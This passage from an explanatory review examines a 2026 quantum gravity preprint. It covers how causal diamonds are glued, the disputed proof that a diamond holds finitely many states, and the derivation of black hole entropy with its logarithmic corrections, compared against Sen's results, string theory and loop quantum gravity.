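- Two regions can lie side by side and share a corner. Their geometries there have to agree, including the area in every direction. The two sides have opposite orientations, so their contributions to a common boost cancel. If the corner was only a dividing line inside a larger region, its frame then drops out of the boundary data.
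- One region can follow another in time across a cap. Here the metric of the cap and the way it bends have to match on both sides.
- Two diamonds can overlap, in which case the metric and the frames have to agree throughout the overlap, up to a change of labels and axes.

The third method deals with caustics, where neighbouring light rays run together. Beyond a caustic, the rays no longer form a clean boundary. The variable v can fail even sooner, because it works as a label only while the area keeps growing. Chandrasekaran therefore ends the first cone at a cap before either problem occurs and covers the caustic with a second diamond, small enough for its own light cones to be regular there. Such a diamond exists around any point of a smooth spacetime.

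The preprint's example is a black hole's photon sphere, the surface on which light can travel in circles. For a black hole of one solar mass, the sphere's radius is about 4.4 kilometres. Rays that leave one point of the sphere along different circles meet again on the opposite side, after about 14 kilometres. A diamond around the meeting point overlaps the first diamond and continues the same spacetime through the caustic. For colliding gravitational waves whose curvature reaches the Planck scale, Chandrasekaran proposes diamonds much smaller than the Planck length.

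This poses no problem in classical geometry, because the spacetime is fixed before one chooses the diamonds to cover it. Stronger shear moves the caustic, so different spacetimes need different covers, and Chandrasekaran chooses one for each solution. But a quantum state can be a superposition of many spacetimes, and the classical argument has no rule for choosing a cover in that case.

### Earlier work on light cones

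The classical ingredients were well established by November 2026. Michael Reisenberger had built the constraints into the description of gravity on light-ray surfaces and published the brackets of the freely chosen data in 2008. Chandrasekaran relies on Reisenberger's papers for both, and credits a 2007 Reisenberger paper with a similar proposal for covering a spacetime with overlapping regions.

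Quantum versions also existed, but they were more limited. Wieland quantized light-cone data without treating gravity as weak, but only for waves whose shear changes in steps along each ray. Each ray then has finitely many variables, so textbook quantum mechanics applies. In that model, the areas of the initial and final cross-sections can take only discrete values, as in earlier work in loop quantum gravity. A later paper by Wieland, *Quantum Geometry of the Light Cone* (2025), uses the shear along the rays to construct a Fock space, whose states are made by adding quanta one at a time. Chandrasekaran also builds a Fock space, but with different variables and for arbitrary smooth profiles.

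Ciambelli, Freidel and Leigh have argued for quantizing gravity before solving the constraints. In *Quantum Null Geometry and Gravity* (2024), they quantized the Raychaudhuri constraint itself. In *The Phase Space of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (August 2026), they derived the brackets for all the data on a stretch of light rays between caustics before imposing either the Raychaudhuri or Damour equation. They warn that in a quantum theory, the algebra of the constraints can acquire extra terms with no classical counterpart, and that solving the constraints early may hide these terms.

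The closest precedent appeared four months before the preprint. Ciambelli and Klinger (2026), in *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*, also start from two intersecting surfaces of light rays, quantize them separately and glue them together at the corner where they meet. Their data include the shear on each surface and, at the corner, the metric, the two expansions and the twist. They work perturbatively and only in regions free of caustics. They also find that moving the corner along the rays does not act reversibly on the region's quantum observables. They represent this move with a quantum channel, a kind of map physicists use when a system can lose information to its surroundings.

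The classical half of the preprint appears to go beyond this work in two ways. It uses the averaged clock to measure a diamond's size, and it obtains independent wave variables from the triangle construction. The preprint's larger novelty is the attempt to quantize all smooth wave profiles at the actual value of G and to use the clock to decide which states belong to a diamond.

Critics have mostly not disputed the classical half of the preprint. Mogni restates the focusing and clock formulas without objection and criticizes what happens when they become operators. Oppenheim rejects the preprint's main claims but writes that the classical part "looks sound to me", because the constraints on light cones become ordinary differential equations with exact solutions. The derivation of Ξ supports this for the Raychaudhuri equation, since it takes only a few lines and involves no approximation.

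Oppenheim adds that the constraints can be solved in more than one way, and that the resulting quantum dynamics will almost certainly depend on the choice. In the classical theory, labeling points on a ray by area, affine parameter or dressing time describes the same spacetime. In the quantum theory, the order in which operators are multiplied matters, and a nonlinear change of variables can alter that order. Chandrasekaran concedes in the closing discussion of the later version that applying the same ordering rule in two such sets of variables need not produce equivalent operators.

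## Does the proof of finitely many states hold?

A causal diamond has a finite number of states only if at least one quantum state has a clock reading below the chosen cap and the number of independent states below the cap is finite. In a comment posted to arXiv on 1 December 2026, Mogni argues that Chandrasekaran has established neither condition. Mogni lists no institutional affiliation and cites section and equation numbers from the first version of the preprint.

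### Are there any states below the cap?

The clock reading depends on focusing, which adds up the squares of the shear along a ray. In classical gravity the shear can vanish, so the least possible focusing is zero. Quantum theory does not allow this, for the same reason that a mass on a spring never comes completely to rest. If two observables X and Y do not commute, the averages of their squares obey

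⟨X²⟩ + ⟨Y²⟩ ≥ |⟨XY − YX⟩|,

which is a form of the uncertainty relation.

Mogni applies it to averages of the shear over a short stretch of a ray, of width h. Two different weightings of the same stretch, called packets, give two observables that can serve as X and Y. Their commutator, XY − YX, involves the slope of one packet multiplied by the other. Halving the width doubles the slope, so the commutator grows as 1/h. If a fixed stretch of the ray is divided among N/2 such pairs, each pair has a width proportional to 1/N and a commutator proportional to N, so the sum of the commutators grows as N². The focusing is at least a quarter of this sum, so its minimum rises without limit as finer detail along the ray is included.

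This is a theorem about the linearized theory, which treats gravitational waves as weak ripples on a round, shear-free light cone with a fixed corner area. The clock amplifies the effect because it contains e^Ξ. If the focusing is at least b beyond some point v₀ on every ray, the averaged reading is at least (1 − v₀)e^b times the radius of the corner. For the 3-metre diamond in the hall, with v₀ = 0.5, that is 1.5e^b metres. If b is 1 at some resolution, every state has a reading of at least 4.1 metres. With ten times as many packets, b is 100 and this lower bound is 4 × 10⁴³ metres, far larger than the observable universe. For any cap, a fine enough resolution puts every state's reading above it, so the diamond has no states left.

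At coarse resolution the effect is negligible. The commutators contain a factor γ, which is 4π times the Planck area divided by the area of the corner patch that a ray represents. If one ray represents the whole corner of the hall's diamond, γ is about 3 × 10⁻⁷¹. Ignoring numerical factors, the least focusing then reaches 1 when N is about 10³⁵ and each packet is about as long as the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Smaller patches have a larger γ, so the effect appears at a smaller N. A theory with a shortest length might not reach this point, but Chandrasekaran assumes no shortest length.

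The first version of the preprint reaches the opposite conclusion, and Mogni traces the disagreement to the order of two limits. Chandrasekaran starts from a Gaussian state of the gravitational field, in which the possible values of each wave variable follow a bell curve, and suppresses the parts with long clock readings. A part with reading u loses the fraction u/(L + u), where L is an adjustable scale. For any finite reading, this loss tends to zero as L grows, which suggests that almost all of the state fits under a high enough cap. But the estimate that the readings are finite holds "at fixed angular and radial resolution".

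Mogni illustrates the problem with the fraction N/(L + N), where N is the resolution and the reading grows with N. If N stays at 1,000, the loss is 0.1% when L is one million and approaches zero as L grows further. If L stays at one million, the loss is 99.9% when N is one billion and approaches 100% as N grows further. The continuum theory contains all wavelengths from the start, so N has to go to infinity before L does.

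Mogni shows that, in the linearized theory, the divergence is not caused by a few extreme cases. That was a possibility because, as Chandrasekaran notes, the average reading can be infinite even when very long delays are improbable. Mogni treats the Gaussian state as a probability distribution over classical wave profiles. If the average focusing is a million times some value M, the probability that a profile has focusing below M is less than 0.2%, and it falls to zero as the average grows. Typical profiles are too jagged to have finite focusing. The first version treats them as smooth, which is correct only for a finite number of waves.

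Chandrasekaran did not present this step as fully proved, describing the estimates as "strong evidence" and acknowledging in a footnote that one of them is heuristic. Everything that follows still depends on this step, because an empty diamond has no entropy to calculate.

### Could the full theory escape?

The proof might still hold in the full theory even though it fails in the linearized one. One of the preprint's main claims is that expanding around weak gravity creates infinities that the full theory does not have, and this could be another example. The exponential in the clock cannot fix the problem, because e^Ξ is always at least 1 + Ξ, so a large focusing still gives a large reading. Any fix would have to come from the commutator, which in the full theory depends on the gravitational field itself.

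Mogni examines two ways this could happen, using the Poisson bracket, the classical counterpart of the commutator. In one, the second polarization rotates the axes used to measure the first. This multiplies the leading part of the bracket between two points on a ray by the cosine of the angle between their axes. As the points approach each other, the angle goes to zero and the cosine to one, so the most singular part of the bracket stays the same. In the other, the local corner area changes. For a ripple of wavelength λ, the field's direct response is proportional to λ and the feedback through the area to λ³, so at a tenth of the wavelength the feedback is a hundred times smaller relative to the direct response. Neither estimate covers products of quantum operators at the same point, where further corrections could be large.

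In any state with finite focusing, the average commutator of a pair of packets must shrink to zero as the packets get narrower, but in the linearized theory it grows as 1/h. These corrections would have to cancel that growth almost completely. Halving every commutator would not be enough, because half of N² still grows without limit. Mogni proves that if the corrections grow more slowly than N², no state with finite focusing exists. For a given focusing, the classical effect of the rotating axes grows no faster than √N. Leaving aside constants, that is at most 100 when N = 10,000, while N² is 100 million.

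A related inequality applies directly to the clock and does not assume weak waves. It limits the sum of the commutators over all pairs of packets, suitably weighted over the corner. The limit is 4/(1 − v₀) times the amount by which the cap exceeds the reading of a shear-free round diamond, and it does not depend on the number of pairs.

Mogni conjectures that the cancellation does not happen, and that the full theory has no states with finite focusing in any regular continuum version. One such state would refute the conjecture. Proving it requires finding, for every candidate state, a sequence of ever narrower packets whose average commutator does not go to zero. Nobody has done this calculation, which must include the fluctuations of the corner and keep ħ at its actual value.

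### A finite trace is a finite dimension

Chandrasekaran argues by contradiction that if any states lie below the cap, there are only finitely many. The argument uses the rule that an imaginary cut through spacetime cannot change a prediction. Cutting the diamond at its corner and summing over all states on the cut, which is called gluing, should therefore give the amplitude for the uncut diamond. The cap also limits the corner area, so an infinite set of states would include infinitely many with nearly the same area. A boost multiplies all of these by nearly the same phase and hardly affects their sum, but in the uncut diamond it weakens the correlation between the shear on the two sides of the corner. Chandrasekaran uses this difference to choose an operator X for which every partial sum in a suitable sequence is zero or negative, while the uncut amplitude is positive.

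This is a contradiction only if the partial sums converge to the uncut amplitude. The partial sums of the series −1 − 1 − 1 − … are also all negative, but they don't converge to a finite value, so no contradiction follows. Mogni objects that the preprint contains no independent proof of convergence.

To see how much this assumption contains, leave out X and simply add up the weights of the states on the cut. A state's weight, the factor with which it enters the sum, falls as its corner area grows. Since the area has a ceiling, no weight can be smaller than some positive number c, and none is larger than 1. The weights of n independent states therefore add up to something between cn and n. For the whole Hilbert space,

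c · dim ≤ Tr ≤ dim,

where Tr is the trace, the sum of all the weights, and dim is the number of independent states. For the diamond in the hall, c is smaller than e^(−10⁷¹), but infinitely many copies of even this number add up to infinity. The trace is thus finite exactly when the dimension is finite. If we may assume that it is finite, we have the result already and do not need the boost.

Oppenheim had made the same objection five days earlier, writing in a parenthesis that the proof "assumes a finite trace". This is right in substance. Chandrasekaran assumes gluing and does not list a finite trace among the premises, but gluing without X equates the trace with the squared norm of the uncut state, and if that norm is finite, so is the dimension. Mogni's inequality supplies the missing derivation.

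It is reasonable to expect any sensible theory to obey the gluing rule, but someone still has to show that this theory does. Appendix E of the first version lists conditions for gluing, including that such closed sums must be finite. As Mogni points out, Chandrasekaran verifies this condition for the causal diamond by citing the result that its dimension is finite, which makes the argument circular. Finiteness can't be assumed, because the first version contains a sum of the same kind that diverges, for matter in a two-dimensional model called JT gravity. An earlier convergence bound in the preprint doesn't show that the sums are finite either, because it only limits the amplitude between two given states. The identity operator on an infinite-dimensional space also has no such amplitude larger than one, but its trace is infinite.

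Mogni also gives an example with infinitely many states. The clock in this example responds only to angular patterns of shear up to a certain fineness. One can add finer ripples to any state below the cap, in infinitely many ways, without changing its clock reading, its corner area or its response to a boost. The preprint's clock responds to all patterns, but the example shows that a cap on the area and a nearly constant boost phase are not enough to make the dimension finite. A valid proof would have to use the way the preprint's clock restricts fine ripples.

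The problem remains if one divides by the trace to compare probabilities instead of raw amplitudes. With n states on the cut, each state has probability at most 1/(cn), which goes to zero as n grows. With infinitely many states, every measurement that picks out finitely many of them has probability zero, but a proper quantum state must give at least one such measurement a positive probability.

This suggests a way to repair the proof. Let w be the weight of one allowed state and p its probability in the uncut diamond. If someone could calculate p independently and show that it is positive and that gluing reproduces it, the dimension would lie between w/p and w/(cp). With made-up values of w = 0.5, p = 10⁻⁶ and c = 0.1, the number of states would be between 500,000 and 5 million.

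Another possibility uses a calculation that Chandrasekaran partly did in Appendix D.3 of the first version. It divides the trace for two copies of the diamond joined in a ring by the square of the trace for a single copy. For n states of equal weight, this ratio is n/n², or 1/n, so n cannot grow forever if the ratio stays above some fixed positive number as more states are included. Chandrasekaran finds a positive lower bound at one loop, but only for a regular family of geometries and under a stronger restriction on focusing than the clock imposes. Mogni thinks the bound could supply the missing input if someone can extend it to all the states that the clock admits.

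The same gap affects Chandrasekaran's argument that gravity in anti-de Sitter space with a reflecting boundary has only finitely many states in any finite energy range. Chandrasekaran joins the boundary to a causal diamond and shows that an infinite trace would let the partial sums become arbitrarily negative, although the gluing rule requires them to converge to zero. Here too, the convergence comes from the gluing rule and not from a calculation. Chandrasekaran also assumes the finite dimension of the diamond.

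### Subtracting the vacuum

Physicists usually deal with an infinite contribution from the vacuum by subtracting it. Chandrasekaran does this for the shear in the boost argument, but has good reason not to do it in the clock. Without a subtraction, focusing is never negative, so a cap on the clock reading also limits the corner area. After a subtraction, focusing would be negative in states that have less of it than the vacuum, and a large diamond could have a small reading. If the focusing could never fall below some number −C, the area would still have a ceiling, but it would be higher by a factor of e^(2C), or about 7.4 for C = 1.

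Known results about quantum fields suggest that no such C exists. Mogni cites a 1997 inequality by Éanna Flanagan for a simple field in two dimensions. Its lower limit on the subtracted square falls to minus infinity as the end of the averaging interval becomes sharp, and the focusing integral has a sharp end. Averaging the result over neighbouring directions does not solve the problem, because if the field can have a focusing of −d in one angular pattern, it can have that focusing in all patterns at once. For patterns up to degree J the total is −d[(J + 1)² − 4]/(4π), which is about −811d for J = 100 and falls without limit as J grows. If one instead averages the shear over directions before squaring it, and this removes the finest patterns completely, the clock no longer responds to them and the number of states is infinite again.

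Mogni proves a further result for the quadratic approximation, which keeps only the leading effect of weak shear on the clock. A burst of shear close to the corner delays the rays only over the short stretch that remains, so the delay goes to zero as the burst approaches the corner. The commutator of two such bursts need not go to zero. Suppose that only finitely many states lay below some threshold above the minimum reading. A finite number d of them would then share the minimum. The two bursts hardly change the reading, so in the limit they would act on these d states as matrices A and B with

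AB = e^(iθ)BA.

AB and BA have the same determinant, so e^(iθd) must equal 1. But one can adjust the strength of the bursts to make θ/2π irrational, and then no positive whole number d satisfies the equation. Infinitely many states must therefore lie below every threshold above the minimum.

The theorem requires the subtracted clock to have a minimum reading and to respond to bursts in the standard way. Mogni leaves open whether the clock has a minimum. If negative readings are possible, only finitely many of the states might have readings between zero and the cap, with the rest below zero.

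The argument's most important limitation is that it fails for the exact classical clock. Bursts near the corner are very steep, so they produce enormous focusing, which the clock exponentiates. In Mogni's construction, a parameter L measures how close the bursts are to the corner. The remaining stretch shrinks as e^(−7L), but the focusing grows at least as fast as e^(2L)/L. At L = 5, the exponent is −35 for the stretch and about 4,400 for the focusing, leaving aside a constant, so the clock's reading becomes enormous. Weakening the bursts enough to keep the reading below the cap makes their commutator vanish, and the determinant argument no longer works. Chandrasekaran relies on this kind of strong-field restriction, so a subtracted version of the exact clock might still admit only finitely many states. Nobody has yet constructed one that also keeps the ceiling on the area.

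### What the revisions changed

By 4 December the preprint had grown to more than 108 pages. Its new closing discussion exists in two versions, so Chandrasekaran must have revised the text at least twice. It is unclear whether either revision responds to Mogni, whom the acknowledgements do not mention.

Neither objection has led to a new proof in the main text. The argument that states exist still rests on "strong evidence" and the same heuristic footnote, though its conclusion, formerly equation (5.19), is now (5.24). The counting argument is almost word for word the same, and its last step still relies on the gluing rule for the claim that the partial sums approach the uncut amplitude. The comparison of signs is unchanged except for its equation number, which was (5.38) and is now (5.43).

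The new discussions describe more openly what is missing. In what appears to be the earlier version (its reference list is shorter), Chandrasekaran writes that the arguments for finiteness need a "more rigorous mathematical footing". The list of things to justify includes the short-distance commutator of the shear, which Mogni's existence objection depends on, but not the convergence of the partial sums.

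The other form, which also has the section on graviton scattering, discusses the existence of states at more length. Chandrasekaran defines a space M, which contains the states with a finite average clock reading and all the limits of such states. The construction needs M to be the whole space of states at a given corner area. Chandrasekaran names a calculation that would prove this and says that the calculation "remains to be done". Mogni's theorem implies that in the linearized theory M contains only the zero vector. Chandrasekaran and Mogni agree that M has not been proved to be the whole space, but they expect opposite answers.

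In the same discussion, Chandrasekaran also accepts that ordering the operators in the clock differently could change which states belong to a diamond. The preprint uses an ordering that keeps the clock positive. This puts an upper limit on the area, but it also retains the vacuum focusing that, in the linearized theory, pushes every state above the cap.

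## How does the paper obtain the black hole entropy formula?

Chandrasekaran treats the inside of a black hole as a causal diamond, assigns a probability to each of the diamond's quantum states, and computes the entropy of those probabilities. The probabilities are defined only if the weights used to calculate them have a finite sum, so the result depends on the disputed proof that a diamond has finitely many states. Even if that proof holds, the factor of one quarter needs a separate explanation, because the proof doesn't determine how many states there are.

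### Marginally trapped surfaces

A diamond in ordinary space is not a black hole, so the derivation needs a condition that singles out black holes. The event horizon is unsuitable because its position depends on the future. Light leaving a surface today may be escaping, but a burst of gravitational waves could fall in tomorrow and make the black hole grow enough to trap it. The data inside a diamond do not determine what will fall in later.

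A marginally trapped surface is a local substitute for the event horizon. Two sets of light rays leave any closed surface at right angles, one going outward and the other inward. The outgoing light from an ordinary sphere spreads, and the ingoing light converges. On a marginally trapped surface, the ingoing light still converges, but the outgoing light neither spreads nor converges, so its expansion Θ is zero. Every spherical cross-section of a static black hole's horizon has this property. While a black hole is growing, its marginally trapped surfaces lie inside the event horizon, and they join it when the growth stops.

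In Section 5.4 of the later version, Chandrasekaran makes such a surface the corner of a diamond. A light cone runs inward from the corner and encloses the interior, ending at a cap before its rays cross. The calculation then sums over the interior states whose clock reading is below the chosen maximum.

### Where the quarter comes from

A boost by η multiplies a state of area A by the phase e^(iηA/(8πGħ)), which changes no probabilities on its own. Chandrasekaran then uses analytic continuation to set η to the imaginary value iπ. The two factors of i multiply to −1, so the phase becomes the real number e^(−A/(8Għ)). A boost mixes time and distance through the hyperbolic functions cosh η and sinh η. When η is imaginary, these become cosines and sines, and the boost becomes a rotation. Setting η = iπ gives half a turn.

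This half turn prepares the future half of the diamond. Gluing that half to its mirror image in time brings in a second half turn, while the ordinary time evolution of the two halves cancels. The weight of a state is therefore

e^(−A/(8Għ)) × e^(−A/(8Għ)) = e^(−A/(4Għ)).

The half turn is a choice of quantum state, justified by the expectation that a freely falling observer near the corner should find empty space. In ordinary quantum field theory, this vacuum looks thermal to an observer with access to only one side of the corner, and the thermal weights are those of a full imaginary turn. In Appendix F of the later version, Chandrasekaran checks the rule for a single graviton whose wave extends across the corner. If the graviton raises A/(4Għ) by 2πν, the freely falling vacuum requires a factor of e^(−πν), which is also the ratio of the half-turn weights.

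Write s for A/(4Għ), and Z for the sum of the weights e^(−s) over all the allowed states. Each state then has probability p = e^(−s)/Z. The entropy is the average of −ln p, which equals s + ln Z, so

S = ⟨A⟩/(4Għ) + ln Z,

where the angle brackets denote an average.

The first term is the Bekenstein-Hawking formula. Its factor of 1/4 comes from multiplying the quantity that generates boosts, A/(8πG), by a full turn, 2π. This calculation does not involve the gravitational waves on the light cone. The equation also holds for any list of areas. If the diamond had only one state, with s = 1,000, then Z would be e^(−1,000), ln Z would be −1,000, and the entropy would be zero, as it must be for a single state. The first term gives the entropy only if ln Z is small by comparison, which depends on the number of states.

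### How many states the formula needs

Suppose the number of states near a given s grows as e^(κs), where κ is a constant. If κ is 0.9, the weights fall faster than the number of states grows, so the sum comes mostly from states with s around 10, and large black holes hardly contribute. If κ is 1.1, the number of states grows faster than the weights fall. The areas are then mostly close to the maximum that the clock allows, s_max, and the entropy is about 1.1 s_max, which is 10% too large. Only κ = 1 gives large black holes with the right entropy.

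Chandrasekaran gets to κ = 1 by asking how Z grows when one raises the cap ℓ on the clock reading. Each state starts to contribute when ℓ passes its own reading. Adding up Z over all caps from zero to ℓ therefore gives Z(ℓ) times the average distance between the states' readings and ℓ. If the average reading is a fixed fraction q of the cap, this relation forces Z to grow as a power of ℓ, with exponent q/(1 − q). With q = 0.8, for example, Z grows as ℓ⁴. The logarithm of a power grows very slowly. Since the area scales as ℓ², the entropy of a large black hole is

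S = ⟨s⟩ + [q/(2(1 − q))] ln⟨s⟩,

up to smaller terms.

The important input is that q stays between 0 and 1 as the black hole grows. Chandrasekaran secures this by fixing the ratio of the cap to the horizon's radius and arguing that focusing delays the clock by much less than that radius. Mogni's theorem contradicts the second point in the linearized theory, where the delay has no upper limit. Fixing the ratio is also a strong assumption, because once the cap is chosen, the list of states determines the average area, which can't be set separately. With κ = 0.9, q would fall towards 0, and with κ = 1.1 it would rise towards 1. Keeping q in between amounts to assuming that the number of states grows as e^(A/(4Għ)), which is the formula itself.

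### The replica trick

Section 5.5 of the later version uses the replica trick to approach Z more directly. Computing the entropy of a density matrix ρ requires the logarithm of ρ, which is hard to compute in a field theory. The trace of a power such as ρ² or ρ³ is easier. For N equally likely states, the trace of ρⁿ is N^(1−n). Treating n as a continuous number, differentiating the logarithm of this trace with respect to n, reversing the sign and setting n = 1 gives ln N, which is the entropy. The same steps also give the entropy when the probabilities are unequal.

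In gravity, the trace of ρⁿ corresponds to n copies of the diamond joined in a ring, so a path around the corner makes n full turns before returning to its start. Chandrasekaran divides this trace by the result for n copies closed separately and takes n close to 1. The preprint calls the method Lorentzian because only the boost at the corner becomes a rotation, while the rest of the geometry stays in real time. Older versions of the trick make time imaginary everywhere.

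The calculation is for a large Schwarzschild black hole, one without spin or charge, and it goes to one loop, which means that it treats gravitons as small independent ripples on the classical geometry. Chandrasekaran first fixes s and computes the number of states per unit of s, multiplied by their weight e^(−s). At the classical level the result is 1, because a small disk that fills in the full turn at the corner contributes a factor e^(+s). The ripples then multiply it by a power of s, whose exponent has two parts:

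- The black hole's curvature alters the spectrum of the ripples. The effect depends on the square of the curvature, added up over the whole geometry. For n near 1, the ring and the separate copies differ in this sum only at the corner, by 64π²(1 − n). Multiplying 64π² by the known coefficient for gravitons, 53/(45 × 16π²), gives 212/45. This goes with the logarithm of the horizon's radius, so for the logarithm of the area it is half as much, 106/45.
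- A change in the black hole's radius turns one classical solution into another and costs no action. It needs separate treatment, which contributes −1/2.

Together they make 167/90. Calculating Z also requires adding up all the areas below the maximum. The width of that range is proportional to s_max, which adds 1 to the exponent. The coefficient of the logarithm in the diamond's entropy is therefore 257/90, or about 2.86, and q is 257/302, or about 0.85.

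### Comparison with Sen's result

The coefficient depends on the ensemble, the set of states included. Sen (2012), in *Logarithmic Corrections to Schwarzschild and Other Non-extremal Black Hole Entropy*, counted states per unit of mass, whereas Chandrasekaran's diamond contains states of every area up to a maximum. To compare the two, Chandrasekaran divides by the width of the range of areas, which subtracts 1 from the coefficient, and then converts from area to mass. Since s is proportional to M², a unit of mass covers a range of s proportional to √s, which adds 1/2. The result is 257/90 − 1 + 1/2 = 106/45.

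Sen's answer for the same ensemble, with the mass fixed and all angular momenta included, is (212/45) ln a, where a is the size of the black hole. The area A is proportional to a², so this is also (106/45) ln A, and the two calculations agree exactly.

| Ensemble | Coefficient of ln A | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond with a maximum clock reading | 257/90 ≈ 2.86 | Chandrasekaran |
| Fixed mass, all angular momenta | 106/45 ≈ 2.36 | Chandrasekaran and Sen |
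| Fixed mass and fixed angular momentum about one axis | 167/90 ≈ 1.86 | Sen |
| Fixed mass, zero total angular momentum | 77/90 ≈ 0.86 | Sen |

For a black hole of one solar mass, the correction at fixed mass is about 420, on top of an entropy of about 10⁷⁷.

A spinning black hole has a smaller horizon than a static one of the same mass, so the mass alone does not determine the area. In Appendix D.4 of the later version, Chandrasekaran estimates that the typical angular momentum is about √s in units of ħ. Spin of this size lowers s by an amount of order one, too little to affect the logarithm. The estimate holds if fluctuations of the spin at the cap always increase the action, which Chandrasekaran states as a condition but does not check.

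Sen worked throughout in imaginary time, where the black hole is a smooth geometry in which time runs in a circle. Ripples in this geometry determine a thermal sum over states. Sen removed the contribution of the hot gas of gravitons around the black hole, treated the ripples that do not change the action separately, and converted the thermal sum into a number of states at fixed mass.

The two methods are more similar than this suggests because, as Chandrasekaran points out, both rely on the same curvature term for gravitons. Sen adds it up over the whole exterior of the black hole, while Chandrasekaran evaluates it at the corner. Both get 64π² because a theorem of geometry ties both results to the horizon being a sphere. At fixed mass, the −1/2 from the changing radius cancels the +1/2 from the change of variable, leaving only the curvature term. The agreement is a check on the treatment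 of the corner and the changing radius, where a mistake would have shifted the coefficient, but it is not an independent calculation of 106/45.

The coefficient also does not test what happens at very short distances. Sen explains that the logarithm comes only from massless particles with wavelengths far longer than the Planck length. Rough estimates indicate that higher loops do not change the coefficient, and massive particles should not either. Additional massless particles do change it; including the photon, for example, lowers the coefficient at fixed mass from 106/45 to 199/90, or about 2.21. Any theory with the same massless particles and the same low-energy behaviour must therefore give the same coefficient. A wrong value would be strong evidence against the preprint, but the right value provides little evidence about the theory beyond its low-energy limit.

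### The predicted distribution of areas

The power law for Z also gives the probability distribution of the area. For a large black hole, the probability that the area is below a fraction x of its maximum is x^(257/90). The area is below half the maximum about 14% of the time and within the top tenth about 26% of the time, and its average is 74% of the maximum. The clock reading is proportional to the square root of the area, and its average is 85% of the cap.

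This spread is unusually wide. A litre of gas at a fixed temperature has almost exactly the same energy at every moment, because the number of states multiplied by their thermal weight peaks sharply at one energy. In the diamond, the number of states grows as e^s and the weight falls as e^(−s), so these factors cancel at every area, and only the remaining power of s favours larger areas.

In the abstract, Chandrasekaran calls this a prediction of "the distribution of area eigenvalues", the values that a measurement of the area could give. The predicted distribution is a smooth curve that applies in the limit of very large black holes. It does not give the individual eigenvalues or the gaps between them, which one would need to compare it with the discrete areas of loop quantum gravity. Nobody could test it on a real black hole either, because it describes an ensemble defined by a cap on the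 clock, whereas anyone who knows a black hole's mass would use the ensemble with fixed mass.

### Does the preprint count microstates?

Oppenheim criticizes the preprint for relying on "an older analytic-continuation argument" instead of counting microstates. In the best-known argument of that kind, from 1977, Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking made time imaginary and noticed that the geometry near the horizon then looks like a flat plane, with time as the angle around a central point. The plane is smooth at that point only if the angle covers exactly one full turn, which fixes the temperature. In units where c and k are 1, the action of the geometry gives ln Z = −4πGM²/ħ. The entropy is ln Z plus the mass divided by the temperature, which is 8πGM²/ħ. This gives the correct result, S = 4πGM²/ħ = A/(4Għ), without identifying any microstates.

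Chandrasekaran sums over states of the interior, whereas Gibbons and Hawking's geometry has no interior. He also claims to take a trace over an actual Hilbert space. All states of the same area have the same weight, so at fixed area the entropy is the logarithm of the number of states. If the trace exists, the formula refers to a definite number of microstates, which Gibbons and Hawking could not claim.

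But the number itself comes from the older argument. The factor e^(+s) comes from the small disk around the corner, and for the disk's action Chandrasekaran cites the same work by Carlip and Teitelboim that supplied the pairing of area and boost. In a footnote, Chandrasekaran states how many independent states lie below a given area, but infers this from Z instead of listing the states and finding that there are e^(A/(4Għ)) of them.

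In Appendix D.3 of the later version, Chandrasekaran comes closer to counting states. The appendix considers a nearly flat diamond with a fixed corner and asks how many combinations of gravitons a limit on focusing allows. The logarithm of this number grows no faster than s^(3/4). For s = 10⁷⁷, this bound is roughly 10⁵⁸, ignoring a constant, so these gravitons account for only a tiny part of the entropy. The bound does not contradict the formula, because it leaves out the corner's own variables and does not apply to the inside of a black hole. But the appendix supports Oppenheim's objection, because it again takes the missing factor e^s from the disk. Chandrasekaran does not identify the states that make up the rest of the entropy.

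The claim that Z is an actual trace depends entirely on the space of states having finite dimension. Chandrasekaran also writes Z as an integral over diamonds prepared near each possible area, in equation (5.66) of the first version and (5.74) of the later one. But as Mogni notes, the contributions to this integral are finite only if the number of states is finite, so the integral is not separate evidence that Z exists.

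### Entropy up to a constant

Earlier work by Witten, Chandrasekaran, Penington and Longo on type II algebras shows that the factor of one quarter in the entropy formula does not require a finite number of states. The trace of such an algebra has no natural scale. If the trace is multiplied by a number λ, every density matrix must be divided by λ to keep its trace equal to 1, and every entropy rises by ln λ. Only differences in entropy do not depend on the choice of scale.

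A row of N spins shows how this can happen. The completely random state has entropy N ln 2, and a fully known state has entropy 0. Subtracting N ln 2 from every entropy gives the random state entropy 0 and the fully known state −N ln 2, which goes to minus infinity as N grows, so an infinite row has no fully known state. A state that differs from the random one in only a few spins still has finite entropy.

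The type II calculation shows that increasing the horizon area by ΔA raises the entropy by ΔA/(4Għ), with the same boost weight that appears in the preprint, but it doesn't determine the total entropy. In a type I algebra, a fully known state has a trace of 1, which fixes the scale and makes the entropy the logarithm of a number. If Chandrasekaran's proof of finite dimension can be repaired, this would be the preprint's contribution to the entropy problem. Otherwise, the factor of 1/4 applies only to entropy differences, largely as before.

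### String theory and loop quantum gravity

Physicists have derived the formula by counting a black hole's states, though not for ordinary black holes. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa studied charged black holes in five dimensions at zero temperature. When gravity is weak, string theory describes such a black hole as a bound collection of D-branes, surfaces on which strings can end, and physicists can count its states. For the standard example, with three whole-number charges Q₁, Q₅ and n, the logarithm of the number of states is 2π√(Q₁Q₅n) when the charges are large. Supersymmetry, a symmetry between two classes of particles, keeps the count the same as gravity becomes stronger. The horizon area of the resulting black hole, divided by 4Għ, gives the same expression without any constant being adjusted to fit.

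The logarithmic terms also agree in several cases. For black holes in one highly supersymmetric four-dimensional theory, counting string states and the imaginary-time method both give −4 ln A. But Sen reported in 2012 that string theory had no concrete count of states for black holes above zero temperature, apart from a special case in three dimensions, so there was no string theory result to compare with 106/45.

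In loop quantum gravity, the lines of a quantum network pierce the horizon, and each one contributes a small, discrete amount of area. Counting the arrangements that add up to a given total area gives an entropy proportional to that area. In the original calculations, the constant of proportionality depends on a free number, the Immirzi parameter, whose value physicists chose to make the constant equal one quarter.

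The coefficient of the logarithmic term cannot be adjusted in this way. Romesh Kaul and Parthasarathi Majumdar found a value of −3/2 in *Logarithmic correction to the Bekenstein-Hawking entropy* (2000), counting states per unit of area without angular momentum. This becomes −1 for states per unit of mass, whereas Sen's value for the same ensemble is 77/90. Sen suggested that the loop calculation misses the contribution of massless gravitons, perhaps because it is hard to recover ordinary spacetime from loop quantum gravity.

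### How much a match is worth

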